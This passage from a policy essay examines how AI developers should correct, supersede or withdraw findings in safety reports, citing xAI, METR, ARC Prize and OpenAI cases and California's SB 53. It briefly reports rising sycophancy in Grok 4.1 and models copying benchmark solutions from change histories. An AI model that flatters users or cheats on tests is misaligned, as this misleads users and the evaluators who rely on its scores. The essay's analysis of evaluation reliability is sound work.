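| Change to the text | The claim now covers only OpenAI's own tests, and AISI's contrary result appears beside it |
| Direction | Weaker safety claim |
| Reason | AISI's report of 28 September 2026 |
| Decision | Keep, restrict or withdraw the model, with a link to the argument |

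A customer considering OpenAI's always-on agents could read the summary in a few minutes. A lawyer investigating an accident two years later could open the edition that was current when it happened and see that OpenAI had not yet qualified its claim. OpenAI could also publish a hash of each edition on release, so that anyone with a copy could later check whether the archived file had changed.

OpenAI would have to write a few additional pages. Most of the work would be in the reassessment, which the EU code seems to require of OpenAI anyway. The two-stage timing would also give OpenAI's staff a month to examine AISI's simulation properly without leaving customers uninformed in the meantime.

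The summary is the part most likely to cause problems, because staff can change it quickly and many customers will read nothing else. If OpenAI softened a warning there without recording the change, the permanent editions would be little help to someone who had relied on the old wording. Even a small edit can matter, as when Meta narrowed the scope of its framework by deleting two words, so every edit to the summary should have its own line in the changelog.

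## Corrected, superseded and withdrawn findings

A developer may change a number in a safety report because someone mistyped it or because the test behind it was broken. Only the broken test gives readers a reason to doubt other results from the same source. There are four main cases, and each needs a different notice:

| Case | What happened | Notice | Should the developer reopen its conclusions? |
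|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | The test was sound, but someone mislabelled or miscopied the result | Old and corrected values side by side, with the date | Only if the new value changes a comparison or crosses a threshold |
| Better evidence | The finding was sound, but a newer one is more informative | A "superseded" label and a link to the newer result | If the newer result weakens the case for accepting the risk |
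| Failed method | The test or analysis did not measure what its authors thought | A "withdrawn" label on the affected passage, with the reason | Yes, wherever a conclusion relied on the finding |
| Retired model | The finding is accurate, but the developer no longer offers the model | The date when service ended | Rarely, unless a later report relies on the finding or copies remain in use |

Developers also cite measurements and benchmarks that outsiders maintain. If an outside evaluator corrects its figures, a report that cites them can become wrong even though the developer made no mistake.

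### Errors in a developer's own results

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) disclosed a mistake in the company's earlier safety reports. One test used several thousand harmful requests in six languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Russian, but because of a wrong setting, the results in "previous model cards" covered only the English requests. xAI didn't list the affected cards, but it had used the test in those for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast.

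This is close to a clerical error, because the old figures may be accurate for English and mainly need a new label. But xAI would still have no evidence of how the older models responded in the other five languages. A model that refuses a request in English might answer it in Arabic, so xAI would have to run the missing tests to support any broader claim.

Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests in its reasoning mode and 5% in its direct mode. xAI warned that these results were not directly comparable with earlier ones and gave no corrected figures for older models, so readers can't tell whether refusals improved or got worse. The card does show that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 7% in Grok 4 to 19% and 23% in the two modes of Grok 4.1. Someone who opens only the Grok 4 card would miss the correction, unless xAI added a notice there.

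xAI's next example is easier to find. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) came out on 12 August, and five days later xAI added a changelog entry naming four tests with corrected results: HackerBench v0.2, Self-harm, MASK and LAB. A separate line records that xAI had moved another test to a harder set of tasks, so readers can distinguish errors from better evidence. But the entry doesn't give the old values or explain what went wrong. A customer who chose the model on launch day would need an old copy of the card to learn whether the corrections mattered.

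### Better evidence and new scoring rules

An evaluator can replace a sound finding with a more certain one. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still lists the previous version beside the new one, which it labels "Current".

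In April 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, an outside evaluator, changed the human baseline it uses to score models on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles from the second-best player to the median player. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation switched because one lucky choice could decide the second-best player's score. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. It scores each level by dividing the baseline number of human actions by the number the model needed, then squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model scores 1%. With a baseline of 12 actions, it would score 1.44%.

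The best launch score in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) rose from 0.37% in the March version, when Gemini 3.1 Pro led, to 0.50% in the April version, when Claude Opus 4.6 led after its score doubled from 0.25%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, although rescoring the same runs under the two rule changes could only have raised it or left it unchanged. Rounding down, new runs or revised puzzles might explain the fall, but the foundation doesn't mention the fall in its account of the change.

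The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) gives the date and a summary of the new rules. However, one section of the April paper still gives the second-best player as the official baseline, so a developer could cite the current version and describe the scoring wrongly. None of this would much affect a safety conclusion, because every model scored below 1% under both the old and new rules.

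### When the method fails

METR's correction of March 2026 was more serious, because it fixed a mistake in the analysis. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software penalised large values of β, which made the curves too flat. For a model that succeeds at most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For example, if a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours when β is 1 but about 5.7 hours when β is 0.8.

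METR fixed the mistake on 3 March, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every 89 days, as METR had estimated, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress. METR's update log had only a one-line notice, but METR published a full explanation on 20 March (METR, 2026). It could recalculate the horizons without testing the models again because it had kept the results of the original attempts.

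The explanation also showed that some defensible choices affect the estimates more than the mistake did. Excluding publicly available tasks would cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR didn't need to withdraw the higher figure, because including those tasks was also reasonable. But a developer that cites it should also give the uncertainty, and its safety argument should be able to withstand a 20% correction.

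A developer that finds flaws in another organization's benchmark can retract its recommendation of the benchmark, but not the benchmark itself. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark from Scale AI. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, after auditing SWE-bench Pro and estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

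OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company checked the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated these before a researcher made the final judgement, and this process found 200 broken tasks. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones, so the errors could raise or lower a model's score.

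The benchmark still supports some conclusions. Frontier models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If exactly 30% of the tasks were broken, models passed at most 33% of the sound tasks at the start of that period and at least 72% at the end. The broken tasks alone therefore can't explain the improvement. Cheating might explain part of it, because The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from projects' change histories.

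OpenAI acknowledged that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, and that it uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework. But its announcement doesn't identify any reports or decisions that had relied on SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety had also adopted the benchmark, for a public dashboard to help "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. If OpenAI had listed its affected reports, readers would have known which ones to recheck, even if a coding score had rarely been decisive by itself.

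### How quickly a claim expires

When a developer retires a model, its old results remain accurate, but people may wrongly apply them to current models. Academic papers have the same problem. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 empirical studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model each study tested was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for 25 journal articles and 56 days for 14 preprints, which authors post before journal review.

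In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model already had a public successor from the same family. Only seven studies identified a model precisely enough to show which version was tested, and only three clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor.

These figures don't show how common the problem is, because Iacono chose the studies for variety and coded them alone, with ChatGPT's help. Every study included an OpenAI model. Nor does the audit show how fast evidence expires, and Iacono calls "half-lives" a metaphor. Its more useful contribution is an untested proposal to judge claims separately instead of giving a whole paper an expiry date:

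| Type of claim | How quickly it may expire |
|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Quickly, after a major successor or a large change in the test software |
| Behaviour of a deployed system, such as refusals | Quickly, when the product, access or policy changes |
| Patterns and causes of errors | Variable, because a pattern can outlast a change in the score |
| Effects on people and institutions | Often slowly, though the effects still depend partly on the model |

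Iacono also proposes a model-currency statement. In it, researchers give the test dates and the exact models and settings, classify the central claim, and list important changes since they collected the data. They also state whether they repeated a preselected group of important cases on a newer model, whether the conclusion changed, and when they will next review it.

The framework only partly suits safety reports. A journal article may be out of date when it appears, while a safety report usually describes a new model and becomes outdated during the months that people use the model. A successor's release can overturn a claim about what "AI" can't do, but not a claim about what an older snapshot can't do. A new elicitation result might overturn a claim about the snapshot. Iacono's classes also omit the most important claim in a safety report, that the safeguards are sufficient for the risk.

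The statement would still be useful if developers added the risk decision that depends on each claim. Researchers may also use it to declare that they plan no further updates. That is reasonable for a finished paper, but a developer shouldn't have that option while it still sells the model.

### What a withdrawal notice should contain

No law or published proposal appears to directly address withdrawing a finding from a safety report. The EU code comes closest, because it requires a changelog when a developer updates its Model Report. Iacono recommends that researchers preserve their original analysis and publish updates as dated additions, even when new results reverse the conclusion, but this advice is for academic papers.

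Scientific journals offer a better model. They usually leave a retracted article online, mark it as retracted and link it to a notice that gives the reason. A developer could do the same for a single finding:

1. Keep the old text and number readable in the archived edition.
2. Mark the affected passage where it appears, as well as in the changelog.
3. Date the notice, explain the error and state which conclusions it affects.
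4. Alert customers, regulators and evaluators who are likely to have relied on the finding.

xAI could add a notice beside the refusal score in the Grok 4 card: "Corrected 17 November 2025. This result covers English requests only. We have not tested the other five languages." The notice would take a few minutes to write, and readers wouldn't have to find a later model's card to learn of the correction.

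Sometimes the old passage will contain something dangerous, such as a working way around a safeguard. Developers could then follow the approach in California's rules on redaction. According to a committee analysis for the California Legislature, developers may redact published documents for public safety, but must describe and justify the redaction as far as safety permits and keep the unredacted information for five years.

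### Whether California's ban covers an uncorrected finding

SB 53 forbids a developer from "making" a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A company might publish a test result in good faith, later learn that the test was broken, and leave the result on its website.

The company would probably argue that it made the statement on the day of publication. The exemption covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", which suggests that the statement should be judged by what the company knew then. The committee's summary of the September 2025 bill lists no duty to correct a published finding. Legislators had considered later corrections to incident reports, since a developer that learns more about a critical safety incident "may" amend its report.

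The attorney general could reply that a company keeps making a claim for as long as it offers the page to customers as current information. That reading is plausible but weaker, because the exemption is written in the past tense. The attorney general would have a much stronger case if the company learned of the error and then repeated the result in a new edition, an advertisement or a successor's report. That would be a new statement, and the company could hardly claim to have made it in good faith.

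The ban also covers only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It wouldn't cover an incorrect score on a test of how much a model flatters users. The bill also bars large developers from misleading people about their compliance with their own frameworks. If a framework promised prompt corrections, a false claim to have made them could break the law even if the original error didn't. A short clause requiring developers to correct material errors within a fixed time of discovering them would be clearer than relying on either ban.

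### A corrected score that crosses a threshold

Suppose a company's framework requires stricter cybersecurity safeguards for any model that passes at least 60% of a 200-task hacking test. A model passes 108 tasks, or 54%, and the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. Five months later, an outside evaluator finds that 30 tasks are broken, mostly because they reject correct solutions. The model had passed four of the 30 broken tasks. Without them, its score is 104 out of 170, or 61%.

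| What relied on the test | Effect of the correction | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| The published score | Rises from 54% to 61% | Mark the old score as withdrawn and show both |
| The claim that the model is below the threshold | No longer holds | Withdraw it and reassess the risk |
| The ordinary safeguards | No longer meet the framework | Add the stricter ones, or restrict access until they are ready |
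| A comparison with the previous model, which passed 96 tasks, including two broken ones | The gap changes from 6.0 to 5.9 points | Correct the figures and keep the conclusion |
| A successor's report that used this model as its safe reference | The comparison may no longer support the exemption | Reassess the successor or find another reference model |
| Results from biology tests | None | Leave them unchanged |

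The company might object that it chose the 60% threshold with the flawed test in mind. A corrected test may need a new threshold, because removing tasks that hardly any model could pass raises every model's score. But the company should apply the stricter safeguards while it works this out, and publish its reasons for any new threshold. Otherwise it could avoid the safeguards after any unwelcome correction by raising the threshold.

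The company might also argue that 61% is too close to 60% to matter. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected score runs from about 54% to 69%, so the true rate could be below the threshold. But the interval for the original score ran from about 47% to 61%, so the company never had strong evidence that the model was below the threshold. A rule requiring safeguards whenever the interval included 60% would have applied on launch day, and the correction would have changed the report without changing the safeguards.

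The successor model is the easiest item to miss, because its report may not mention the broken test. Any record linking the company's claims to their evidence should therefore also cover later models' reports.

### Visible corrections and candour

Requiring visible corrections could make companies less candid. xAI disclosed its mistake voluntarily, and critics can now quote the admission. Like the duty to update a report, a correction requirement gives companies a reason not to recheck old results, especially when a correction would show that a model on sale is riskier than the company had claimed. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

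Quiet edits spare the company embarrassment but harm readers. Customers who saved the old report continue to rely on the wrong number, and evaluators who compare models may combine corrected and uncorrected results. Anyone who later finds both versions may suspect a cover-up, even if the company only fixed a typo. Quiet edits also prevent outsiders from learning which tests fail often.

Lawmakers can reduce the first problem without accepting the second. They could require only a changelog line for a trivial error, and give quick corrections the same protection as quick incident reports. They could also apply the duty equally to corrections that make a model look safer, so that a notice wouldn't automatically mean bad news. Even without these measures, a company can still be candid under a rule requiring visible corrections, whereas readers usually can't recover a record that the company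 has overwritten.
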